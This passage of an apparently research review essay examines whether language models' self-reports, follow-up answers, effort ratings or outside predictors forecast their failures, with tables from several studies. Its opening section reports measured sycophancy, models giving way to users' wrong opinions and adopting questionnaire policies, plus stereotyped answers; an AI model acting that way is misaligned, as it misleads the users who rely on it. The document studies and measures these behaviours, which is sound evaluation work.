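Some failures are behavioural, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether specific questions predict behaviour better than broad ones. Their broad questions came from the Big Five, a standard personality questionnaire with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Their specific questions followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people do from their attitudes and intentions towards a particular action. One statement, for a card game that measures risk-taking, was "I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

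Eleven models answered both questionnaires, played the card game and did three other tasks, which measured sycophancy (giving way to other people's opinions), honesty (stating and revising confidence reliably) and implicit bias (sorting words in line with stereotypes). Each model went through 54 versions of the set-up, which varied the sampling temperature, random seed, system prompt and policy described in the questionnaire, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The correlations show whether a model behaved differently in the versions where it reported different intentions, but not which individual questions it would get wrong.

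| Behaviour | Specific report and behaviour, same conversation | Specific report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one kind of session and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

The Big Five scores had correlations of at most about 0.07 in either arrangement, even though the researchers used the best-performing trait for each task. *The Personality Illusion* also found that broad traits don't reliably predict models' behaviour. Questionnaires on narrower subjects can fail too. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and some correlations were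 negative.

The sycophancy results show why it matters whether a model is questioned and tested in the same conversation. The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly stable between sessions, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not. When the questionnaire was part of the conversation, models tended to adopt the policy it described, so it changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. Someone who wants to know how a model will treat its users has to ask in a separate conversation, and the models' reports there didn't predict their sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models detailed characters to play, which made their reports more consistent but didn't make them match behaviour.

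The strongest correlation in separate conversations was for implicit bias, and it was negative. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Such reports could be good predictors, but only for someone who already has enough results to know that the relationship is reversed. The direction also varied by model. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship in separate conversations, while Qwen 235B went from +0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a negative relationship even within one conversation.

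### Which questions predict failure

A narrow question is useful only if the model reports the property in question accurately and that property affects whether the model fails. Familiarity with an author meets both conditions, because a model can hardly identify a writer whose work it has barely seen. In the medical exam, the model's reports of student difficulty were inaccurate, and student difficulty didn't affect whether the model failed. The feeling-of-knowing question was about an ability that the models nearly always had. An overall forecast is about failure itself, so only its accuracy matters. A narrow question can do better only if the model's greater accuracy in reporting the property outweighs the property's imperfect link with failure.

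The property also has to vary among the tasks in question. As with effort, asking about running time or familiarity helps much less when the tasks are similar in length or the people are similarly famous.

Questions that meet these conditions don't have to be about the model itself. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave only slightly lower time estimates for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent", though their estimates for a skilled human were three to four times as long. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that asking a model what capable AI agents in general would do predicted its behaviour as well as asking it about itself. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (+0.35 against +0.24). The average has an advantage because it contains less noise. But after controlling for how the models behaved on average,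 the researchers found a correlation of only 0.04 between a model's report about itself and its behaviour (interval −0.06 to 0.14).

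## Fitting a predictor to the model's own answers

Predictors fitted to a model's replies often rank its answers much better than a single confidence question does. However, they also use labelled outcomes, more questions and sometimes a more flexible formula, and most experiments change several of these at once.

### Fifty yes/no questions

Sam and colleagues call their method QueRE, short for follow-up question representation elicitation. The inputs to its regression are the model's replies to about fifty yes/no questions that follow its answer. For a question x, the model's most probable answer a and a follow-up question q_j, the input is the probability of "yes" rather than "no":

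z_j = P(yes | x, a, q_j)

The researchers ask each follow-up question separately, so that no reply can influence another. The full list of inputs, z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_d), also includes one overall forecast made before the task, one made after it and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer options.

The researchers wrote nine of the follow-up questions themselves. Eight of these ask in slightly different words whether the model stands by its answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "Are you certain?" GPT-4 wrote the other 40, and most of them concern the model in general, such as "Do you have a personality?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?" None of the questions is about effort, difficulty or familiarity. QueRE therefore tests whether many replies contain more usable information than one, not whether narrow reports predict failures better than overall forecasts.

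When a company hides a model's output probabilities, one can instead ask each follow-up question k times with random sampling and use the share of "yes" replies. If the model's true probability of "yes" is z, this share has a standard error of √(z(1 − z)/k), which is at most 0.16 for ten samples. Asking fifty questions ten times each takes 500 replies for every answer. Sam and colleagues prove that with n labelled examples the error in the regression weights shrinks at the rate 1/√n + √n/k, so k has to grow faster than √n. When they simulated the sampling for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, AUROC fell by less than 0.02. But the AUROC with exact probabilities was only 0.59, and guessing gives 0.5, so the loss could be about a fifth of the margin over guessing.

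The regression gives successes and failures equal total weight, however rare either is. This hardly affects the ranking of questions, but it shifts the predicted probabilities. If a model is right 90% of the time, a question with a true 90% chance of success gets a forecast of about 50%. Reading the forecasts as success rates requires rescaling them first.

### Where fifty questions beat one

The table compares QueRE with the post-task question "Do you think your answer is correct?" on its own. The fourth column gives the best of the signals that use only the model's outputs, without follow-up questions. Self-consistency measures how much ten repeated answers agree, and semantic entropy does the same after grouping answers that have the same meaning.

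| Dataset | Model | One confidence question | Best signal without follow-up questions | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | LLaMA3-70B | 0.80 | semantic entropy, 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | self-consistency, 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | self-consistency, 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | LLaMA3-70B | 0.61 | semantic entropy, 0.90 | 0.96 |
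| WinoGrande (common sense) | LLaMA3-70B | 0.52 | semantic entropy, 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval | LLaMA3-3B | 0.57 | answer probabilities, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | semantic entropy, 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Code Contests (programming) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | semantic entropy, 0.56 | 0.79 |

QueRE had a higher AUROC than the single confidence question in all 39 combinations of dataset and model, although the difference was below 0.01 in three of them. The gains in mathematics and programming are the most interesting, because the single question was almost useless there. On HaluEval, LLaMA3-3B's answer probabilities alone did as well as QueRE, which includes them.

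For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the regression used the post-task forecast along with all the other replies, but the other replies didn't improve on the forecast alone. Self-consistency's small lead may be due to chance, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.017 with 1,000 test questions. A shortage of labels can't explain the lack of improvement, because LLaMA3-70B gained 0.15 on the same dataset with equally few labels.

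The scoring method may be part of the explanation. On SQuAD, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a model that wrote the right name inside a full sentence got no credit. A fitted predictor could then do well by detecting the answer's format. On Natural Questions, the researchers began each prompt with two worked examples to get answers into the expected format. If the LLaMA models kept to the format less reliably than the GPT models, QueRE would have had more format errors to detect. Sam and colleagues didn't test this.

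The 0.96 on CommonsenseQA should also be read with caution. The pre-task forecast was a weak signal there, with an AUROC of 0.58, yet 81% of the answers it flagged as wrong were wrong. A signal that weak can't raise the proportion far above the overall error rate, so LLaMA3-70B must have failed about three quarters of the questions or more. Random guessing among five options would get 80% wrong. Perhaps the model often picked the same letter regardless of the question. Predicting its success would then mostly mean recognising when that letter was right, which requires knowledge of the subject but not of the model's limits.

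### New datasets, new models and fewer questions

Sam and colleagues also fitted the regression on one dataset or model and tested it on another, without any labels from the new one. The last column of the table gives the share of QueRE's usual gain over the single confidence question that remained in these tests.

| Fitted on | Tested on | One confidence question | QueRE, transferred | QueRE, fitted on the new data | Gain kept |
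|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 70B | Natural Questions, 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 64% |
| Natural Questions, 70B | SQuAD, 70B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10% |
| SQuAD, 3B | SQuAD, 8B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 31% |
| SQuAD, 8B | SQuAD, 70B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 42% |

The transferred predictor was better than the confidence question in all four cases, but in three of them it lost more than half of its advantage. These transfers were also fairly easy, because both datasets consist of questions with short factual answers and all the models belong to one family. Transferring from trivia to programming, or from one company's model to another's, would be a harder test.

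Five to ten follow-up questions provide most of the gain from using fifty. For LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, the single confidence question gave an AUROC of 0.79, five to ten follow-up questions gave about 0.90, and the full set gave 0.95. On the other datasets the researchers checked, AUROC also rose with the number of questions, but by less and less.

### Unrelated sentences instead of questions

In another experiment, Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with ten sentences unrelated to the task, written by GPT-4o, such as one about winds in an ancient forest. They added each sentence after the model's answer and recorded the probability of "yes" as before. For LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HaluEval, these probabilities still helped predict which answers were right, although real follow-up questions generally worked better.

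The probability of "yes" after a sentence about a forest can't be a report about the answer, because the sentence contains no question. But that probability still depends on the whole prompt, which includes the original question and answer. For example, long answers, or answers about obscure subjects, might make "yes" slightly less likely. If such answers are also wrong more often, the regression can use that small change to predict failure.

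A regression on the QueRE features could distinguish between versions of LLaMA3-3B that store their numbers in 16 bits and 32 bits, with an AUROC of 0.99. The single post-task confidence question reached only 0.51. Storing the numbers less precisely should have little effect on what the model knows or how sure it ought to be, so most of what the regression picked up there was probably unrelated to confidence.

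A reply can therefore predict failure even if the model didn't respond to the content of the question. Similarly, a narrow report such as an effort rating can improve a fitted predictor even if the model didn't assess its effort, because a regression will use any rating that varies with the outcome, in either direction. The AUROCs that Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated from raw effort ratings are somewhat better evidence of self-assessment. The researchers decided beforehand that high effort should go with failure, and an accidental relationship could just as easily have run the other way. But a model that has learned to associate the word "effort" with anything that looks like mathematics would produce the same result.

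The source of the signal can matter even to someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. Accidental relationships, such as one between an answer's length and its correctness, are likely to change with the dataset or the scoring rule. That could be one reason QueRE lost so much of its advantage when the dataset changed.

### Combining the seven ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined their seven ratings in several ways and compared each combination with a logistic regression on confidence alone. Their two flexible methods, random forest and gradient boosting, both use 200 decision trees, which group answers by a series of cut-offs on the ratings. A random forest builds its trees separately and averages their predictions, while gradient boosting builds each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the average changes in AUROC, along with the gain from the best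 single rating over raw confidence.

| Models | Tasks | Best single rating | Plain average of all seven | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 proprietary | standard | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 9 open | standard | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| 3 proprietary | hard | +0.07 | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 9 open | hard | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.17 |

The plain average did worse than confidence in every row, and boosting did better. But much of boosting's gain could come from effort or ability alone. Compared with the best single rating, boosting gained about 0.02 to 0.08 in three of the rows and lost about 0.05 in the first. With enough labels, a combination that includes the best rating should not do worse than that rating, so the trees may have overfitted, or the two calculations may differ in some other way. The difference in baselines is unlikely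 to explain the loss, because regressing on confidence alone should leave its AUROC almost unchanged.

Effort was the most important rating in both kinds of tree model, and ability usually came second. Confidence was never in the top two. This ranking may overstate effort's importance, since the usual importance score for trees favours ratings with many useful split points, and the confidence ratings are bunched at the top of the scale.

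#### Recognising the task

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into five equal folds, fitted the predictor on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set once. They don't report keeping all the questions from one task in the same fold. If they split the questions at random, a task with 100 questions would have about 80 of them in the training data each time.

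The predictor could then learn to recognise tasks from the models' ratings. For example, questions about the periodic table, most of which the models answered correctly, might typically get ratings of low effort, high ability and average pleasantness. Decision trees suit this well because they can pick out a specific combination of ratings, and even ratings of pleasantness or self-esteem can help to identify a task.

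How far this alone could go depends on the success rates. If every task has the same number of questions and p_i is the success rate on task i, a predictor that knows only the task has

AUROC = ½ + (sum of |p_i − p_j| over all pairs of tasks) / (2 × Σp × Σ(1 − p))

Bhattacharyya and colleagues give average success rates for 32 standard tasks, ranging from 4% to 94%. The formula gives 0.74 with these rates. This figure would probably be higher for a single model, because averaging over twelve models evens out some of the differences between tasks. A spreadsheet of past success rates for each task would do equally well without any self-reports.

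Their results for separate task categories reduce this problem but don't remove it, since each category still includes several tasks. Within the 19 categories they tested, a cross-validated logistic regression on all seven ratings had an AUROC only 0.024 higher on average than the best single rating. The gain was largest for mathematical reasoning (0.63 to 0.69) and almost zero for tasks where the model judges something against criteria (0.732 to 0.736). The true gain may be a little larger, because the researchers chose the best single rating in hindsight.

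Holding out whole tasks would be a better check. The researchers would fit the predictor on all tasks but one, test it on the remaining task, and repeat for each task. If the predictor had only learned to recognise tasks, its score would fall to about 0.5.

### Labels, flexible formulas and extra questions

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, come closest to showing what labels contribute when the model is asked no extra questions. They tested three GPT-4.1 models on four question-answering datasets, starting from a single confidence score in the style of P(True). They first used the labels only to rescale this score, dividing its log-odds by one fitted number. This reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.06 but did not change any AUROC.

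For each new question, Mbacke and colleagues then found the 20 most similar questions in a labelled collection and gave the classifier a record of which ones the model had got right. Adding this record to the confidence score raised AUROC by only 0.015 on average, and from 0.743 to 0.747 for GPT-4.1 on CommonsenseQA. When they also included scores based on 20 further answers to the same question, the average gain over confidence alone rose to 0.07. Labels greatly improved calibration in this experiment, but most of the improvement in ranking came from new information about the answer.

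Labels may help more when used in other ways. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes predictors trained on records of which prompts a named model answered correctly, including a version that is given only the prompt and the model's name. Labels also help much more when there are several ratings to weigh. With one rating, a regression can improve the AUROC only by reversing the rating's direction, which would turn the 0.45 of GPT-3.5's confidence on GSM8K into 0.55. With seven ratings, boosting had an AUROC 0.17 to 0.27 higher than the plain average, which used no labels.

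A more flexible formula made little difference to QueRE. Sam and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network for 14 combinations of dataset and model, and AUROC rose by 0.003 on average, with gains in nine cases and losses in five. Mbacke and colleagues found that logistic regression did better on some datasets and a random forest on others. Flexibility might matter more for the seven ratings, because a low effort rating can mean either that the question was easy or that the model gave up early. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared trees that had seven ratings with a regression that had one, so their figures don't separate the effect of using trees from the effect of adding ratings.

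Extra questions can improve the ranking even if they all ask for the same thing. Suppose someone asks for confidence in M different wordings. Each rating has the separation d between successes and failures used in the earlier bell-curve model, and any two of the ratings have a correlation of r among successes and among failures. The separation of their average is

d × √(M / (1 + (M − 1)·r))

If one wording has an AUROC of 0.71, the average of seven has an AUROC of 0.73 when r is 0.8 and 0.77 when r is 0.5. This gain of 2 to 6 points requires no questions about effort or ability, and it is about as large as the gain from combining all seven ratings in most of the comparisons above. Under the formula, additional questions help less and less because the separation can never exceed d/√r.

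However, averaging can't easily explain QueRE's largest gains. For averaging to raise LLaMA3-70B's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.80 to 0.95, r would have to be about 0.25 or lower, which seems far too low for questions as similar as "Are you sure?" and "Are you certain?" The regression must have used something else in the replies, whether real information about the answer or an accidental sign such as the answer's format.

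### Narrow questions against reworded ones

A direct test of whether narrow questions are worth asking would compare them with an equal number of reworded confidence questions and fit both sets to the same labels. Sam and colleagues came closest when they had GPT-4 write two more sets of 40 follow-up questions, one meant to be as varied as possible and the other meant to be similar, with some questions that merely rephrased others. For LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the varied set was not reliably better. The researchers suggest that questions that look varied to people don't necessarily produce varied features. This result doesn't support the idea that variety explains QueRE's success, but it also doesn't test effort or difficulty ratings, which neither prompt to GPT-4 mentioned.

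Bhattacharyya and colleagues have already collected half of the data for a proper test. The other half would come from asking the same models, after the same answers, to rate their confidence and respond to six rewordings of that question, such as how sure they are or how likely a marker would be to accept the answer. The scale and the order of the questions would have to match the original, and each set of seven would need its own conversation so that neither set could influence the other. Researchers would then fit the same kind of regression to each set, hold out whole tasks, and compare the AUROCs within tasks.

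A third set could replace the six rewordings with ratings of something irrelevant to the answer, to measure how much a regression can extract from any reply. The test would also need to be large, because with 3,200 questions per model, a difference of 0.02 between two sets would be only about twice its standard error, even before splitting the questions by task.

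## Predicting failure without asking the model about itself

If a model's effort ratings mainly reflect how hard the questions are, another model could rate the questions just as well, and nobody would need to ask the first model about itself. Several research groups have tested this by comparing how well a model predicts its own success with how well an outside predictor does.

### Twenty models and one yes/no question

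*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. Twenty models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were asked whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then had their answers checked. The benchmarks were SQuAD without its reading passages (which turns it into trivia), MMLU-Pro exam questions without their answer options, LegalBench questions about contracts, competition problems from MATH and Omni-MATH, and SciCode, which tests scientific programming. A typical prompt was "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?" The model explained briefly, then answered yes or no.

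Moran and Whiting looked for what they call individuated metacognition. A model has this ability if it can judge its chance of answering a particular question correctly, without attempting it, better than a signal shared by all models would allow.

Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same way and still disagree often, because one of them answers yes more readily. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of the questions and another to 40%, and the first answers yes to every question that the second does. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.41, although nothing in the replies suggests that they rank the questions differently. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden score for every question and answers yes when the score passes that model's threshold. In this example the tetrachoric correlation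 is 1.

Moran and Whiting then looked for factors, which are hidden scales that many models share. The largest factor accounted for 55% of the variance in the models' replies on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The models largely agreed about which factual questions they could answer and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. But the agreement was incomplete, since LegalBench had two factors of similar size (36% and 31%) and even SQuAD had a second factor of 29%. Moran and Whiting attribute SQuAD's second factor partly to noise from models that give nearly the same reply every time. The method's assumptions did not hold in mathematics and programming, so they treat those results as exploratory.

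### Contested questions

A shared sense of difficulty is useful only if it is accurate. Moran and Whiting scored each question on the main confidence factor and on the main performance factor, then correlated the two scores. They repeated this for contested questions, where 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
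|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The models were fairly good at recognising questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong, and much worse at the rest. Moran and Whiting think confidence follows surface signs of difficulty, such as length and vocabulary.

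The correlation falls partly because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to explain. If this halved the spread of the performance scores, a correlation of 0.59 would drop to 0.34 even if confidence and performance were related exactly as before. For it to drop to 0.23, the spread would have to shrink to about a third of its original size. Moran and Whiting also report 1,015 contested SQuAD questions, although they say they sampled 1,000 in all, so the exact figures may need correcting.

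### Whether the more confident model does better

Agreement between models doesn't rule out some private knowledge. To look for it, Moran and Whiting checked, for every pair of models, whether the one that answered yes was more likely to be right when the other answered no. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

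The covariance, a simpler measure of the same relationship, makes it clear what the test picks up. Let c be a model's confidence on a question (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p its performance (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For models A and B,

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_A, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A)

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's. If A's confidence predicts B's success as well as its own, and the same holds for B's confidence with A's success, the four terms cancel.

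The cancellation fails when one model is much weaker. If B gets every question wrong and always answers no, c_B and p_B never vary, and only cov(c_A, p_A) is left. The pair then gets a positive score even if A's predictions reflect only which questions are hard for everyone. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every benchmark but MATH.

They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each model's replies paired with its own results. This preserves the first two terms and removes the last two. On every benchmark except MATH, the shuffled data gave a clearly higher tau than the real data. The two cross-model terms must therefore be large, which means one model's confidence predicts another model's success almost as well as its own.

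Yes/no replies are a coarse measure for this test, though. In the bell-curve model used earlier, converting a confidence rating with an AUROC of 0.71 to yes or no at the best cut-off lowers the AUROC to 0.66. If the AI model is optimistic and says yes to 90% of the questions it will get right, the AUROC falls to 0.61, losing half of the rating's margin over guessing. Private knowledge could be lost in the same way. Moran and Whiting chose yes/no questions because different companies' models use graded scales differently, which would have made the models harder to compare.

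### One model's judgement against the average of all

Moran and Whiting partly address this objection in a follow-up. For one or two models per benchmark, they asked the yes/no question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of yes replies as a graded forecast. They compared this forecast with the average of all the models' single replies and with two logistic regressions fitted to past results. The first regression used 19 simple features of the question, such as its length. The second also used those features, plus 21 features of the explanation the model wrote before answering yes or no, such as its number of hedging words.

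| Benchmark and model | AUROC of the model's own judgement | Average judgement of all models | Classifier on the question | Classifier on the question and the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
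| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The average of all the models' predictions was a better guide to a model's success than the model's own prediction in six of the seven rows, and tied in the other. This is evidence against treating a model as the authority on itself, but it doesn't prove that self-predictions contain no private information. Averaging cancels individual errors, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, so a model's prediction could reflect a little private information and still be less accurate than the average.

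The classifier on the reasoning text beats the model's own judgement by 0.05 on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from LegalBench, and without that row it is below 0.01. LegalBench mixes 38 types of contract clause, so the classifier may have learned which types Gemini Flash gets wrong. Where the classifier does win, the model's explanation contains information that its yes-or-no judgement leaves out. When Moran and Whiting also gave the regression the text of the model's answer, the length of the earlier explanation had the largest weight, and longer explanations predicted failure. Explanation length is similar to the effort rating, but it is measured rather than reported by the model, and it takes no extra work to collect.

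The classifier's performance also depended on the subject. Its AUROC was about 0.66 when it was fitted on MATH and tested on Omni-MATH, or the reverse. It did no better than guessing when transferred between mathematics and factual questions.

### Solving the problem in order to rate it

MATH was the exception in the test of pairs, because the more confident of two models with equal accuracy still tended to do better. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. The median tau for those pairs was 0.129. There was no significant effect when both models or neither had this training.

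The prompt asked the model to briefly explain its confidence. The reasoning models often used the explanation to solve the problem, then answered yes or no based on how that went. Moran and Whiting detected this with a rule that looked for at least three of five signs, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and a reply of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to check the rule against, but report that the difference between the two kinds of model was obvious.

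A forecast of this kind can be accurate, but it is a report made after the task. Barkan and colleagues ruled out this possibility by switching off hidden reasoning. The same concern applies to any narrow report from a reasoning model. If the model works through a problem before rating how hard it will be, the rating may be accurate without the model knowing its own limits.

### Swapping the predictors

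Moran and Whiting tested models without training them further. *Generalized Correctness Models* tests whether a model can learn to predict its own correctness better than another model can. The researchers trained pairs of models on about 10,000 records of whether a given model had correctly answered questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Each model learned to predict its own results and, in a separate run, the other model's results. In some runs the predictor saw only the question, and in others it also saw the answer.

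A strong model may predict all models well, so a fair comparison averages over both models in a pair. Each model then counts once for predicting itself and once for predicting its partner, so differences in general strength cancel out. The table applies this averaging to the published AUROCs.

| Pair | Predictor sees | Average AUROC, models predicting themselves | Average AUROC, models predicting each other |
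|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question only | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question only | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | question only | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 |

When predictors see only the question, models predict their own failures better than another model does by at most about 0.01 AUROC, which is roughly the standard error of a single AUROC here. When predictors also see the answer, self-prediction is slightly worse. A predictor that sees the answer can check it, so knowledge of the subject matters more than knowledge of the model. Qwen2.5-72B, the better of the two large models at exam questions, judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did (0.875 against 0.788).

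Training might have hidden some natural self-knowledge, so the researchers also had five models without that training judge their own and each other's answers. The average AUROC was 0.685 for their own answers and 0.694 for each other's. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models. Its AUROC on the answers of the small model Gemma3-4B was 0.82, compared with 0.59 when Gemma judged its own answers.

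If self-knowledge contributes so little, a predictor could also learn from other models' records. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B's own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained on Qwen3-8B's record alone. On Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. The general version had eight times as many training records, which may explain much of its lead. Even so, what a predictor learns from some models' records evidently helps it predict the correctness of others.

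A version trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Rescaling with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

### Questions on which models disagree

These comparisons could miss private knowledge because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of similar-sized models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A signal that predicts whether model B will succeed is then nearly as good for predicting whether model A will.

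Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it processed the question or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. They gave better predictions on factual questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, but not on mathematics questions. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the advantage on those factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the outside models included a larger one.

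This is the best evidence that model-specific information exists, and it makes sense that it appears on factual questions. Whether a model remembers a particular date depends on accidents of its training, whereas a proof's length is the same for every model. But the size of the advantage depends on which questions are tested. The outside probe was trained on data in which the two models usually agree, then tested only on questions where they don't. On those questions, anything it had learned about the other model's own success pushed its predictions in the wrong direction. On an ordinary mix of questions, the same private information gave almost no advantage.

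### Rating the task on eighteen scales

An outsider can also predict failure from a description of the task, without asking any model to estimate its chances. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics that each rate one kind of task demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before, and volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. These two resemble the questions about familiarity and effort that other researchers ask the model itself.

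GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that a panel of five people had agreed on. A nineteenth number, added to the 18 ratings, gave the chance that a random guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions and trained a random forest for each model to predict its successes from the 19 numbers. The ratings contain nothing about the model being predicted, so the only information specific to that model is its record of past results.

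Zhou and colleagues compared this with two other outside predictors. One was a random forest on word embeddings, which are numbers that summarise a question's vocabulary. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the full text of the questions. Each table cell gives the AUROC and then the expected calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

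| Predictor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |
| Llama trained on the question text | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |

The word-embedding row shows that a high score in the first column may not carry over to new benchmarks. That predictor scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.48 on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned to recognise where each question came from. The demand ratings lost about a quarter of their margin over guessing when the benchmark was new, so most of what they captured was more general. But these AUROCs pool many kinds of task, so the 0.84 can't be compared with an AUROC for stated confidence from a narrower set of questions.

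AUROC fell more on new benchmarks for reasoning models. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 had already solved 84% of the collection.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, which allows a small check for self-knowledge. Its ratings predicted its own success better than any other model's, but the lead over the largest Llama model was only about 0.01 in all three settings.

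Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the method in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. The collection of questions seems not to have grown, since the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists the same 16,108. Models released since then would probably solve nearly all of them, so predicting current models' failures this way would require harder questions and new records.

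### Facts that a model can predict about itself

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of its reply would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behavior. If both relied only on the training examples, neither should have had a consistent advantage.

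The self-trained model predicted more accurately in every comparison. Llama 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted to match, without any new examples of that behaviour.

Before training, the models predicted about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 49%, but the models failed to predict longer outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

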